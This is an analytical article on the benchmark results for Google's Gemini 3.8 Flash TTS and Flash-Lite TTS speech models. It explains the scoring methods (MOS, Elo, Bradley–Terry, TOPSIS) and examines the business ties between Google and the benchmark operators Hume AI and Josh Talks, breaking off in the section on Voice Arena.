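# How Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS scored on speech-generation benchmarks

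## The two models, the claims made for them, and how synthetic speech is scored

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio. Audiobook publishers, dubbing studios and makers of telephone agents use it in place of a human reader. On 23 September 2026, Google released two TTS models in its Gemini family, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS. They follow Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, released in April 2026. Google reported first and second places for the new models on several benchmarks, which are standard tests where competing systems perform the same task. These benchmarks differ in what the models read aloud, who judges the result, and how the judgements are turned into a score.

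### The release

A request to either model consists of a script, a voice and optional directions for the performance. The models read the script word for word, according to Google's developer guide, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*. A direction for a whole turn, such as "whispered urgently", goes into a separate field so that the model does not read it aloud. A momentary event, such as a cough, a sigh or a short pause, goes into the script itself in angle brackets. Such directions are called style tags, and some benchmarks measure how faithfully a model follows them. Both models can also perform a dialogue between two speakers from one script.

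Developers can pick from a library of more than 2,000 ready-made voices, according to *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026). Flash TTS can also copy a real person's voice from a 30-second sample, after a check that the person has consented, or create a new voice from a written description, a technique called voice design. Google's example descriptions include a high-energy DJ from Melbourne and a Japanese dragon. The choice of voice can affect the scores, because a listener who prefers one clip to another may just like the speaker better.

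Google aims Flash TTS at games, audiobooks and podcasts, and Flash-Lite TTS at high-volume work such as dubbing and voice agents. Flash TTS supports 130 languages and Flash-Lite TTS supports 101, according to Deutscher (2026, *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models*). Flash-Lite TTS doesn't offer voice design, so voice-design test results apply only to Flash TTS.

### The claims and where they come from

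Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes most of the claims on the two models' product page, *Speech generation*. It reports that Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS placed first and second on the Overall Quality Index, a combined score for reliability and expressiveness from the voice-technology startup Hume AI. It also reports that Flash TTS placed first on Hume AI's Voice Design Benchmark, in a table with two rivals, ElevenLabs and Inworld.

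Hume AI, a startup, does business with the companies whose models it tests. *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* invites makers of voice models to have Hume AI evaluate their systems or design custom evaluations for them. The startup also has a tie to Google. Its chief executive, Alan Cowen, and several of its engineers moved to Google DeepMind in January 2026 as part of a licensing agreement, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026). Eight months later, Cowen was one of two people who signed *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello* (Rechis and Cowen, 2026), the Google blog post announcing the new models. He had previously run the company whose tests supplied the leading results. This is a reason to look closely at how Hume AI calculates its scores, though it is not evidence that any score is wrong.

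Google DeepMind also claims "top positions amongst competitors" on Voice Arena in seven languages: English, Japanese, Brazilian Portuguese, Vietnamese, Modern Standard Arabic, Mexican Spanish and Hindi. Voice Arena is a leaderboard that ranks systems by the votes of human listeners. VoiceArena's *What 44,000 Human Votes Reveal About Where Text-to-Speech Models Actually Fail* (2026) reports that the leaderboard had collected more than 44,000 votes by June 2026.

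The remaining claims come from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, rather than from Google. It reported that the Gemini 3.8 release placed first on Pronunciation Robustness, its test of whether a system reads difficult text correctly, and second on its Provider Voice Arena, a leaderboard of listeners' votes on which each system speaks with its maker's own voices. Google DeepMind's product page mentions neither result. In April, however, Google's launch announcement for the earlier model, *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*, cited a score of 1,211 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as its evidence of quality.

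Press coverage left out much of this detail. The headline on the technology news site SiliconANGLE called both models "benchmark-topping". Deutscher's article beneath it is more exact, reporting that the models took the first two spots on a Hume AI benchmark and outperformed "several competing models" on several language versions of Voice Arena. Deutscher also writes that Google carried out the Hume AI evaluation. *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* (Keverenge, 2026) placed the models "at or near the top" on Voice Arena and noted that ElevenLabs scored higher in two of Hume AI's categories, individual voice quality and human-like variation. The article's picture captions attribute Voice Arena to Hume AI, but Google DeepMind's page presents them as separate evaluations, so a reader who merges them will count two sources of evidence as one.

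### Ratings, votes and correctness checks

Researchers score synthetic speech in three main ways. One is a rating test, in which listeners grade each clip from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The average over all listeners and clips is the mean opinion score (MOS). If five listeners give a clip 5, 4, 4, 3 and 4, its score is 4.0. The International Telecommunication Union standardised the procedure for telephone speech, and speech researchers adopted it.

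Listeners can give the same clip different grades, and a clip earns a higher grade among poor recordings than among excellent ones. Once most systems sound good, their average grades also cluster near the top of the scale. A variant called MUSHRA reduces these problems by having listeners grade several versions of a clip side by side, from 0 to 100. Picovoice, a vendor of speech software, calls listening tests the industry's gold standard but also describes them as slow, expensive, easy to manipulate and impossible to reproduce. For those reasons, some developers use software that predicts the grade a listener would give. Others have an AI model that can process audio judge the speech, as in the 2025 benchmark *EmergentTTS-Eval*, which also generates its test cases automatically.

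In a blind pairwise test, a listener hears two clips of the same text without knowing which systems made them, and picks one. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, listeners choose the clip that sounds more natural. Pairwise tests don't require listeners to interpret a rating scale, and they still separate systems when all of them are good. But a vote only compares the two clips, so one can win even if both mispronounce the same name. The Artificial Analysis arenas also don't allow ties, so listeners who hear no difference have to guess, and their guesses pull the result towards an even split.

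Correctness checks compare the speech with a known correct answer. The usual automatic measure is the word error rate, for which a speech recogniser transcribes the audio and a program compares the transcript with the script.

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the script

If the transcript of a 20-word script has one wrong word and one missing word, the error rate is 2/20, or 10%. This method can miss errors in words that have one spelling but two pronunciations. If a system reads "the bandage was wound tightly" with the "wound" that means an injury, the recogniser may still spell the word correctly. Human reviewers catch such errors, and Artificial Analysis uses them for Pronunciation Robustness. A correctness score is meaningful without comparison to another system, although it depends heavily on how hard the test sentences are. It doesn't measure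 how appealing the speech sounds, since a flat, lifeless reading can get every word right.

Voice Arena and the Provider Voice Arena use pairwise comparisons. Pronunciation Robustness is a correctness check, and Hume AI's Overall Quality Index is a composite score with its own scale.

### From votes to Elo scores

Leaderboards of pairwise votes usually report an Elo score, after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised the system to rate chess players. The score is a relative rating. The gap between two systems' scores gives the share of votes that the higher-rated one should expect when listeners compare the two directly:

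expected vote share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

For a gap of 20 points, the exponent is −20/400 = −0.05, and 10 to that power is about 0.891. The expected share is 1/1.891, or about 53%. For a gap of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, 10 to that power is about 0.562, and the expected share is 1/1.562, or about 64%.

| Gap in Elo points | Expected share of votes for the higher-rated system |
|---|---|
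| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A 20-point lead thus means that 47 listeners in 100 would still pick the other system, even though the lead looks respectable on a leaderboard. The share measures how often listeners prefer a system, not how strongly. If two systems were identical except that one ended every clip with a faint click, most listeners might vote against that one, and a trivial fault would produce a large gap.

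To get from a pile of votes to a set of ratings, statisticians use the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each system a positive number, its strength. If system A has strength a and system B has strength b, the model puts the probability that a listener picks A at a/(a + b). A system with twice its rival's strength should win two votes in three. Strengths turn into Elo scores through a logarithm:

score = 400 × log10(strength) + constant

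With that substitution a/(a + b) becomes the expected-share formula above, and a tenfold difference in strength becomes a gap of 400 points.

The strengths come from a maximum-likelihood fit, which finds the values that make the actual votes most probable. Suppose listeners cast 100 votes on each pairing of three systems. A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 60 to 40, and A beats C by only 55 to 45. The first two results alone would place A about 141 points above C and predict that A gets 69% of the votes against C, far more than the actual 55%. No three ratings can reproduce all three results, so the fit places A about 35 points above B and B about 35 above C. Those ratings predict shares of 55% for A over B, 55% for B over C and 60% for A over C. These shares differ from the actual votes in every pairing, but they give each system the correct total of 115 votes for A, 100 for B and 85 for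 C.

The model is useful because it can rank two systems that no listener compared directly, using their results against shared opponents. But it assumes that all systems can be placed on a single scale from worse to better. If listeners preferred A to B for its warmth, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its pace, no ranking would match all three preferences, but the model would still produce one.

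Artificial Analysis calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model and reports them on an Elo scale. According to its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, it recomputes the ratings several times a day from the whole history of votes, with no extra weight for recent ones. Chess federations, by contrast, traditionally adjust a player's Elo rating after each event, so the order of the games affects the result.

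### Anchors, confidence intervals and comparisons between leaderboards

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every system on a leaderboard would not change any prediction. The leaderboard's operator therefore has to choose a reference point. Artificial Analysis sets one model in each arena to 1,000 and reports the others relative to it. A score of 1,212 there means 212 points above that model, or an expected 77% of the votes against it.

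Ratings also carry sampling error, because another set of listeners would have voted a little differently. Leaderboards report this as a 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the votes collected. Its width depends mainly on the number of votes, and halving it takes four times as many. In an even contest with 1,600 votes, chance can shift the result by about 2.5 percentage points either way, or about 17 Elo points.

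Many leads at the top of speech leaderboards are smaller than this. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that Fun-Realtime-TTS, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had taken first place with a score of 1,219, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS at 1,214. A five-point lead corresponds to winning 50.7% of votes. The interval for Fun-Realtime-TTS ran from 1,203 to 1,235, which includes Gemini's score, so the votes were not enough to determine which model listeners preferred.

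Partial overlap needs more care. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* in early August 2026, the top three systems were these:

| System | Elo score | 95% confidence interval | Range of possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simba 3.2 | 1,229 | 1,213 to 1,245 | 1–2 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus | 1,227 | 1,211 to 1,243 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 1,212 | 1,199 to 1,225 | 3–5 |

The order of two systems means little when their intervals overlap widely. The intervals of Simba and Qwen-Audio almost coincide, so either could be the real leader. The interval of Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS overlaps Simba's only at the edges, and their ranges in the last column do not overlap, so Gemini is probably behind Simba.

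This arithmetic works only within a single leaderboard. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS had 1,212 points at Artificial Analysis in early August. *AI voices beat humans on emotion in Askable benchmark* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that it scored 1,101 that same month on VOICE-H, a benchmark from the research company Askable Labs. Google DeepMind reports a score of 1,051 in the English section of Voice Arena. These differences don't show that the model changed, because each leaderboard has its own anchor, texts and listeners. The model's 1,101 points put it first on VOICE-H, ahead of recordings of real people, while its 1,212 points put it third at Artificial Analysis. Scores also can't be compared across Artificial Analysis's overall, language and accent leaderboards, because the company fits each one separately.

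The gap between two systems can only be measured from their scores on the same day, because Artificial Analysis refreshes its texts over time and refits every rating as votes arrive. Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models*, a later listing, gives 1,349 as the highest score, for Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus. That is 120 points above the leading score of early August. On a single leaderboard, a gap of that size would give the newer system two votes in three against the August leader, but the August leader's own score may have changed since then.

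## Hume AI's tests of overall quality and voice design

Google's Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS placed first and second on the Overall Quality Index, which comes from Real World VoiceEQ, a benchmark that Hume AI launched in July 2026. They scored 0.920 and 0.914 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best rival in Google's table, Cartesia's Sonic 3.6, scored 0.840. Hume AI's public leaderboard page, *Real World VoiceEQ*, labels this score "Overall". Its figures match Google's to two decimal places for all eight systems in Google's table, so the two names refer to the same measure. Deutscher wrote that Google carried out the evaluation, but Hume AI publishes the results as its own.

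### What the systems read

The benchmark has four leaderboards, which Hume AI's *Real World VoiceEQ Bench* lists as speech recognition, speech understanding, live voice agents and TTS. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, describe how Hume AI designed the tests. For the TTS part, they ran 31 system configurations on up to 496 prompts. The prompts belong to 30 separate tests, which the researchers sort into seven groups:

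| Group | What the systems read or perform | Highest average in July 2026 (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Acting and role fit | Audiobook narration, sports commentary, stand-up comedy, casual speech | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, 3.97 |
| Expressiveness | Lines with a stated or implied emotion, sarcasm, a change of emotion in mid-sentence | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, 3.64 |
| Voice identity | One voice under emotional stress, in different physical states, at extremes of delivery | Fish Audio S2 and Cartesia Sonic 3.5, 3.53 |
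| Language stability | Sentences that switch into another language, words with one spelling and two pronunciations | Inworld TTS-1 Max, 3.55 |
| Reliability | Names of medicines, strings of letters and digits, structured data | Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS, 3.89 |
| Long-form stability | Long passages, with checks for a drifting voice or worsening sound | Kokoro-82M, 3.54 |
| Acoustic quality | Mostly recordings from the expressive tests, which listeners check for noise and distortion | Cartesia Sonic 3.5, 3.37 |

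Each system produced three recordings of every prompt. The researchers kept all three, so no system was judged only on its best one.

Each system normally spoke with its maker's default voice. In July these were Kore for the Gemini models, Rachel for ElevenLabs, Alloy for OpenAI, Katie for Cartesia and Ashley for Inworld. Listeners' taste in voices matters little in a test of medicine names, but more in one of audiobook narration. Flash TTS also has many other voices, which may not perform as well as the one tested.

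Some prompts include a direction, such as an emotion to convey. Hume AI gives systems that cannot accept directions the same text without one, so these systems may lose marks for lacking the feature. That is fair for customers who want to direct performances, but customers who only need plain narration would not use the feature.

The prompts are mostly in English, and other languages appear in the tests where a sentence switches into German, Spanish, French, Italian or Japanese. The index therefore provides little evidence about the 130 languages that Flash TTS supports.

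### The listeners and their grades

Human listeners judge the TTS recordings. Hume AI also tried AI models as judges, but their grades matched the listeners' poorly when there was no stated correct answer, so Ayllon and colleagues use them only as a supplement. They recruited native English speakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada for the English tests, and native speakers of the second language for tests that included one. The listeners' average age across the whole benchmark was about 39.

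At least three people graded each recording without knowing which company's system had produced it. They heard up to ten recordings per session, in random order, and rated them one at a time rather than comparing systems in pairs. Most questions used a scale from 1 to 5, and the wording depended on the test. For example, graders judged whether two clips sounded like the same speaker in a voice-identity test, and whether the delivery fit the intended emotion in an expressive test.

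Hume AI's launch post includes an example of how listeners' answers become a grade. Qwen3-TTS, an open model from Alibaba, told a joke. Listeners gave it an average of 2.67 for whether the joke was funny, 1.00 for the intonation of the punchline and 1.00 for voice quality. An average of 1.00 means every listener chose the lowest mark. The clip's grade is the mean of the three averages, 1.56.

Hume AI collected 785,679 TTS ratings for the July edition. A listener who answers two questions about a clip contributes two ratings, so these came from about 392,000 individual listenings. Each system received more than 12,000 listenings, spread over roughly 1,270 recordings.

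### From grades to a score between 0 and 1

A grade of 3.5 may be excellent for stand-up comedy and mediocre for reading out a booking code. To put the tests on a common scale, Ayllon and colleagues convert each grade into a z-score, which measures how far it lies above or below the average for that test:

z-score = (grade − average grade in the test) / standard deviation in the test

The standard deviation measures how spread out the grades are. Suppose a comedy test has an average grade of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. A clip graded 3.2 gets a z-score of 1. In an easier test with an average of 3.2 and the same standard deviation, a clip needs a grade of 4.0 to get the same z-score.

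Hume AI then corrects for strict and lenient listeners with a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that splits each grade into contributions from the system, the listener and the text. If one listener graded every system a point lower than other people did, and by chance heard many clips from one company, that company's plain average would fall. The model estimates the listener's strictness from all of that listener's grades and removes its effect. Hume AI calls the results "rater-controlled".

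Hume AI bases the overall score on two rater-controlled measures, one for expressivity and one for reliability. It builds them from individual questions across all the tests rather than from whole groups of tests. In the comedy test, for example, the question about the punchline could count towards expressivity and a question about sound quality towards reliability. Hume AI's definition on the leaderboard does not list which questions count towards which measure.

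The last step combines the two measures with TOPSIS, short for "technique for order of preference by similarity to ideal solution". It's a general method for ranking options on several criteria. Imagine a square chart with expressivity along one side and reliability along the other, both running from 0 to 1. The ideal corner has the best value on both, and the opposite corner has the worst. Each system is a point on the chart, and its score depends on its distance from the two corners:

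score = distance from worst corner / (distance from worst corner + distance from ideal corner)

A system with 0.75 for both expressivity and reliability is 1.061 from the worst corner and 0.354 from the ideal one, so its combined score is 1.061/1.415, or 0.75. A system with 1.0 for expressivity and 0.5 for reliability has the same average, but it is 1.118 from the worst corner and 0.5 from the ideal one, so its combined score is only 0.69. The method therefore favours a balanced system over a specialist with the same average, which suits a customer who needs both qualities.

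The score also depends on the positions of the corners, which the standard version of TOPSIS sets using the best and worst values that any system in the comparison achieved. For example, if there is a single criterion and grades range from 1.5 to 4.5, a system with a grade of 4.2 has covered 2.7 of the 3 points between the worst and the best, so it scores 0.90. If the organisers drop the weakest systems and the new worst grade is 3.0, the same system has covered 1.2 of 1.5 points and scores 0.80, although its speech is the same.

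Hume AI's definition on the leaderboard doesn't explain how it places the corners or how much weight each measure gets. The July technical report doesn't either, because it contains no overall score. If Hume AI follows the standard version, a system that came first for both expressivity and reliability would sit exactly on the ideal corner and score 1. Flash TTS scored 0.920, so in that case another system must have beaten it on at least one of the two. Google DeepMind's page gives only the combined figure, so it doesn't show which quality accounts for the lead.

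### Hume AI's own case against a single score

In the July report, Ayllon and colleagues argue against using a single overall score like the one Google cited from this benchmark. They write that a single mean would hide real differences between systems, and they recommend a profile with a separate result for each capability group. Hume AI made the same point in its launch post, ten weeks before Google cited the score, and reported that no system configuration ranked among the top five in all eight groups. The technical report has the same finding but counts seven groups.

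The detailed July results show why the researchers were cautious. Fish Audio S2, an open model, reached the top five in four groups, more than any other system. The three Gemini models in the test did so for acting, expressiveness and reliability, but none did for voice identity, language stability, long-form stability or acoustic quality.

Systems with other strengths score much lower overall. Kokoro-82M, a small open model, led long-form stability in July, but on 19 October 2026 it ranked 28th on the overall leaderboard, with a score of 0.54. Inworld TTS-1 Max, which led language stability in July, ranked 20th with 0.65, and Fish Audio S2 ranked 14th with 0.72. The long-form results would be more useful than the overall score to a publisher who needs one steady voice for a ten-hour audiobook.

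Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS's score is evidence that the index doesn't favor Google's models by design, even though its two measures have nearly the same names as two of the three groups where Gemini models did well in July. The model led both acting and expressiveness in July and was in the top five for reliability, yet it scored only 0.783 on the index. The index's reliability measure probably covers much more than medicines and booking codes, though Hume AI may also have changed its tests or collected new grades since July.

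### The index against rival systems

Google's launch table compares its two new models with five systems from other companies. Hume AI's leaderboard listed 39 systems on 19 October 2026. The table below shows the leaderboard's top ten and the remaining systems from Google's table.

| Rank on 19 October 2026 | System | Hume AI's leaderboard | Google's launch table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | 0.92 | 0.920 |
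| 2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS | 0.91 | 0.914 |
| 3 | ElevenLabs v4 Turbo | 0.91 | absent |
| 4 | ElevenLabs v4 | 0.90 | absent |
| 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS | 0.88 | absent |
| 6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS | 0.86 | absent |
| 7 | Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 0.84 | 0.840 |
| 8 | xAI Grok TTS | 0.79 | absent |
| 9 | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 0.78 | 0.783 |
| 10 | ElevenLabs v3 conversational | 0.77 | 0.769 |
| 13 | OpenAI gpt-4o-mini-tts | 0.74 | 0.740 |
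| 15 | ElevenLabs v3 | 0.71 | 0.706 |
| 25 | Inworld TTS-2 | 0.58 | 0.576 |

Google's models still ranked first and second on that date, but their lead was far smaller than in Google's table. In that table, Flash TTS is 0.080 ahead of the nearest competitor and 0.151 ahead of the best ElevenLabs system. On the leaderboard, ElevenLabs v4 Turbo scores 0.91, which is between 0.006 and 0.015 behind Flash TTS, allowing for rounding. Flash-Lite TTS is second, ahead of ElevenLabs v4 Turbo by less than 0.01.

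Hume AI doesn't date the entries on its leaderboard, so it may have added the ElevenLabs v4 models after Google's launch. If so, Google had no v4 scores to report. Either way, readers who see only Google's table will think ElevenLabs is far behind, which was no longer true by mid-October. The table also includes Inworld's TTS-2, which scored 0.58, but not its TTS-2 Flash, which scored 0.68.

Neither the leaderboard nor Google's table gives confidence intervals. If Hume AI tested the newer systems on the scale of its July edition, with thousands of listenings per system, a difference of 0.08 is unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference of 0.01 could easily be. Ayllon and colleagues leave paired statistical tests, which would check whether two systems really differ on the same prompts, to future work. Until Hume AI reports such tests for the index, the safest reading of the October leaderboard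 is that the new Gemini models and ElevenLabs v4 share the top.

The index also can't predict how often listeners will prefer one system to another, as a gap of 80 Elo points can. A gap of 0.080 on the index is a difference in position between two corners of a chart. A high place on one kind of test doesn't guarantee a high place on the other. Simba 3.2 led the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in early August but was 12th on Hume AI's in October, with a score of 0.75.

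### Variation, dialogue and style tags

Below the overall score, Google DeepMind lists results for three narrower abilities. These differ from the index's two halves, and the company doesn't explain how they relate to the index.

| System | Human-like variation | Multispeaker | Style tag control, single tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash TTS | 4.58 | 4.14 | 4.34 |
| Flash-Lite TTS | 4.51 | 4.10 | 4.32 |
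| ElevenLabs v3 | 5.00 | 3.85 | 3.89 |
| ElevenLabs v3 conversational | 4.97 | no score | 3.97 |
| OpenAI gpt-4o-mini-tts | 4.22 | no score | no score |
| Inworld TTS-2 | 3.76 | no score | 4.15 |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 3.40 | no score | 3.37 |

Human-like variation concerns how much a system's delivery changes from one turn of a conversation to the next. A system loses points for varying either less or more than a human speaker. Both ElevenLabs systems scored higher (5.00 and 4.97) than both Gemini models (4.58 and 4.51).

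A score of 5.00 would be odd for an average of listeners' grades. If the scale ends at 5, every listener would have had to give ElevenLabs v3 the top mark for every clip. The score may instead come from an acoustic measurement, such as a comparison of changes in pitch and loudness with those in recordings of people. Google DeepMind doesn't specify the method. Either way, the test measures how much the speech varies, not whether it varies in the right places. This may partly explain why ElevenLabs v3 leads here but has an overall score of only 0.706.

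The multispeaker test covers performances with more than one voice. Flash TTS scored 4.14 and ElevenLabs v3 scored 3.85. Only Google and ElevenLabs have results, so Google's first place means it beat one rival. Google DeepMind doesn't say whether the other systems lack the feature or weren't tested.

On style tags, the Gemini models lead all four rival systems that have a score. The closest is Inworld TTS-2, which scored 4.15 against 4.34 for Flash TTS, even though it has the lowest overall score of the systems in Google's table. The test uses one tag at a time, so it doesn't measure how well the models handle a line that combines several directions, such as a whisper, a foreign accent and rising panic.

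Google DeepMind gives no sample sizes for these tests, so readers can't tell whether small gaps could be due to chance. If each score were the average of 100 recordings, and the grades had a standard deviation of 1 point, chance alone could shift the difference between two systems by about 0.28 points either way. The multispeaker lead of 0.29 would barely exceed that margin, and the lead of 0.19 over Inworld on style tags would fall within it. With 1,000 recordings per system, the margin would shrink to about 0.09, and both leads would be well above it.

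### The Voice Design Benchmark

Google's other first place at Hume AI is for voice design, in a comparison of Flash TTS with two rivals.

| System | Overall, English | Accents | Voice qualities, single tag | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash TTS | 71.4 | 60.8 | 74.6 | 3.82 |
| ElevenLabs Voice Design v3 | 70.8 | 45.4 | 76.6 | 3.65 |
| Inworld Voice Design | 69.8 | 35.8 | 76.3 | 3.57 |

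This benchmark is much less clearly documented than the index. Google DeepMind doesn't say on its page who judged the voices, how many descriptions the test contains or which accents it covers. The July technical report includes voice-design systems from ElevenLabs and Inworld among its 31 configurations, but none of its seven groups is a voice-design test. On its leaderboard page, Hume AI also mentions a similar analysis of "voice controllability", which examines whether models can create a requested voice, follow delivery instructions and hold a role.

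Flash TTS's overall lead is small, at 0.6 points over ElevenLabs and 1.6 over Inworld. The lead is also only for English, which is clear from Google DeepMind's table but not from the accompanying text. Flash TTS also leads in the multilingual test, which uses a separate scale, apparently out of 5.

Flash TTS led on accents, scoring 15.4 points more than ElevenLabs and 25.0 more than Inworld. It came last on single voice qualities, 2.0 points behind ElevenLabs and 1.7 behind Inworld. Google DeepMind gives no examples of these qualities, but elsewhere on the page it mentions age, pitch and texture as traits that a user can adjust.

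If the overall score is a weighted average that includes accents, the accent result probably decides the ranking. For example, if accents make up a tenth of the score, Flash TTS's 15.4-point accent lead over ElevenLabs adds about 1.5 points to its overall lead. That overall lead is only 0.6 points, so Flash TTS must lose about 0.9 points on everything else. ElevenLabs is ahead on the rest of the English benchmark if accents count for more than about 4% of the score (0.6/15.4). For Inworld, the threshold is about 6% (1.6/25.0).

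The overall score cannot be a weighted average of only the accent and voice-quality scores, because the weights would have to differ between systems. Flash TTS scored 60.8 for accents and 74.6 for voice qualities, which gives its overall score of 71.4 if accents have a weight of 23%. That weight would have to be 19% for ElevenLabs and 16% for Inworld. Either the overall score includes other tests that Google DeepMind left out of its table, or Hume AI combines the results in some other way. A missing test could plausibly be one that uses several tags at once, since the label "single tag" suggests that a counterpart exists.

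The accent result may be the most useful number in the table for a game studio that needs characters from many places. Flash TTS scored highest of the three systems on accents, but 60.8 is the lowest of its three English scores, so accents remain difficult for it. The benchmark gives no reason to prefer Google's model for a deep or hoarse voice with no particular accent.

### The relation between Hume AI and Google

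Alan Cowen, who signed Google's launch post with Leland Rechis, founded Hume AI in March 2021, according to Contrary Research. He had previously led Google AI's Affective Computing team, which focused on emotion, and he returned to Google in January 2026.

WIRED first reported the move, and the licensing agreement behind it, on 22 January, according to PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts*. Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Licenses Hume AI Tech and Hires CEO* says that about seven engineers went with Cowen and that the licence is non-exclusive, so Hume AI can still supply other laboratories. Hume AI remained an independent company and appointed Andrew Ettinger, previously at the data company Appen, as its new chief executive.

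The two companies did not disclose the financial terms and declined to give details beyond the licence and the staff moves. It is therefore unclear whether Cowen kept shares in Hume AI, or whether Google makes continuing payments to the startup under the licence. Google DeepMind's product page and Hume AI's leaderboard present the scores without mentioning the deal.

Hume AI has also tested Google's speech models outside the public benchmark. Six days after the launch, it published a case study, "Evaluating Google's multi-speaker TTS", by Sharath Rao, Kimberly Lo and Alice Baird. Hume AI's *Voice Is Becoming AI's Primary Interface. Our Evaluation Methods Haven't Caught Up* links to it. The case study's subtitle presents it as an argument for private evaluations, which Hume AI sells. Rao and Baird also co-wrote the July technical report. Hume AI writes in *The science behind emotionally intelligent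 voice AI* that it designed tests of multi-speaker dialogue for "a major frontier lab" to identify priorities for the lab's next model. It doesn't name the lab, but the subject matches the case study so closely that the lab is very probably Google. It is not clear whether this work influenced the 3.8 models or will influence a later version.

This is ordinary business for Hume AI. Its *About* describes the company's work as building "the data and evaluation layer" for voice AI. Hume AI supplies training data to AI developers and calls itself an "independent research partner" to them. According to the company, the platform that runs its public benchmark also lets customers collect listeners' preferences and use them to improve their models. Hume AI has also been open about the commercial value of owning the standard, listing a trusted way of scoring voice systems among the assets that become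 scarce when competing models grow alike.

Until recently, Hume AI was a direct competitor of ElevenLabs. In 2025 it launched its own TTS model, Octave, and published a blind comparison in which 180 listeners preferred Octave's audio quality to that of ElevenLabs in 71.6% of trials, VentureBeat reported. On Hume AI's current leaderboard, its open model TADA ranked 32nd of 39 on 19 October, with a score of 0.48.

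Other facts count against the idea that Hume AI simply favours Google. Cowen is not one of the technical report's 14 authors, and the report appeared six months after he left. Hume AI ranked Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS ninth, behind systems from Cartesia and xAI, and it lists ElevenLabs v4 almost level with Google's newest models. The deal could not have directly influenced listeners' grades, because they did not know whose system they were hearing.

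Bias could still enter through the tests' design, even if Hume AI acts in good faith. Hume AI chooses the prompts, the questions that count towards each half of the index, and the way the two halves combine. Cowen and the engineers who moved with him worked on expressive speech at Hume AI, and Google licensed the resulting technology. If the Gemini team now shares Hume AI's idea of what a good performance sounds like, its models may do well on Hume AI's tests for that reason alone. Listeners with other tastes might then rank the systems differently.

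A company could also raise its score by buying private evaluations from Hume AI, which are built on the same research and infrastructure as the public benchmark. Customers can rerun a private set of tests before each release, learn where Hume AI's listeners find fault, and fix those faults first. Rivals can buy the same service. Some of the fixes make the product better for everyone, and some may only raise the score. Ayllon and colleagues at Hume AI tested 11 speech recognisers from a public leaderboard and found signs in most of them that training had fitted them to the benchmark. In one check, they silenced names and numbers in the test recordings to see which models would "transcribe" the missing words anyway. They ran no such check on TTS systems, and there is no evidence that Google tuned its models to Hume AI's tests.

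## Voice Arena's listener votes in seven languages

Google's evidence for the new models in languages other than English comes mainly from Voice Arena, which ranks systems separately for each language. In Google DeepMind's table, a Gemini 3.8 model has the highest score in each of the seven languages. The lead over the best rival ranges from 2 points in Hindi, which is practically a tie, to 184 points in Japanese and Modern Standard Arabic.

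### The company behind the leaderboard

The Indian company Josh Talks appears to run Voice Arena, which calls itself an independent research and evaluation lab. Voice Arena's account on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, belongs to Josh Talks. ASU+GSV Summit's *Shobhit Banga* lists Banga as a co-founder of Josh Talks. Banga also co-wrote a post about Voice Arena's speech-recognition data, *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language* (Bezzam, Banga and colleagues).

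Josh Talks started with live events where speakers told inspiring stories, and grew into a large publisher of videos and courses in Indian languages. It now also has a speech business, which sells voice datasets and evaluations to AI labs and has built a conversational voice model for Hindi. The company lists Ankur Capital and the Michael & Susan Dell Foundation among its investors.

The June 2026 analysis of 44,387 votes is signed "VoiceArena Research" and is on a different website from the leaderboard. It very probably comes from the same organisation, because the Hugging Face account also spells "VoiceArena" as one word and all six languages in the analysis are among the seven that Voice Arena lists.

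Voice Arena publishes its leaderboard results and sells private evaluations separately. Its rule for the public rankings is that "nobody can pay to change, delay, hide or move a result". It also plans to build datasets that target the weaknesses its evaluations find. A developer could buy this data to improve its ranking without breaking the rule, much as Hume AI's customers could use private evaluations to improve theirs.

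Some companies pay Josh Talks for tests. *An Independent Third Party Tested Our Voice AI*, published by the voice-AI vendor Commotion, reports favourable results in eight Indian languages and discloses that Commotion commissioned the study from Josh Talks Research. The study was separate from the public leaderboard. Google's known connection is with another part of the Josh Talks business. The ASU+GSV Summit profile lists Google among the partners of Josh Talks in a passage about programmes for young people. There is no evidence that Google paid for its leaderboard results.

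### How listeners compare the systems

Voice Arena runs blind pairwise tests in which native speakers it has vetted choose the better of two speech samples or declare a tie. It turns their votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model and publishes each rating with a confidence interval and a range of possible ranks.

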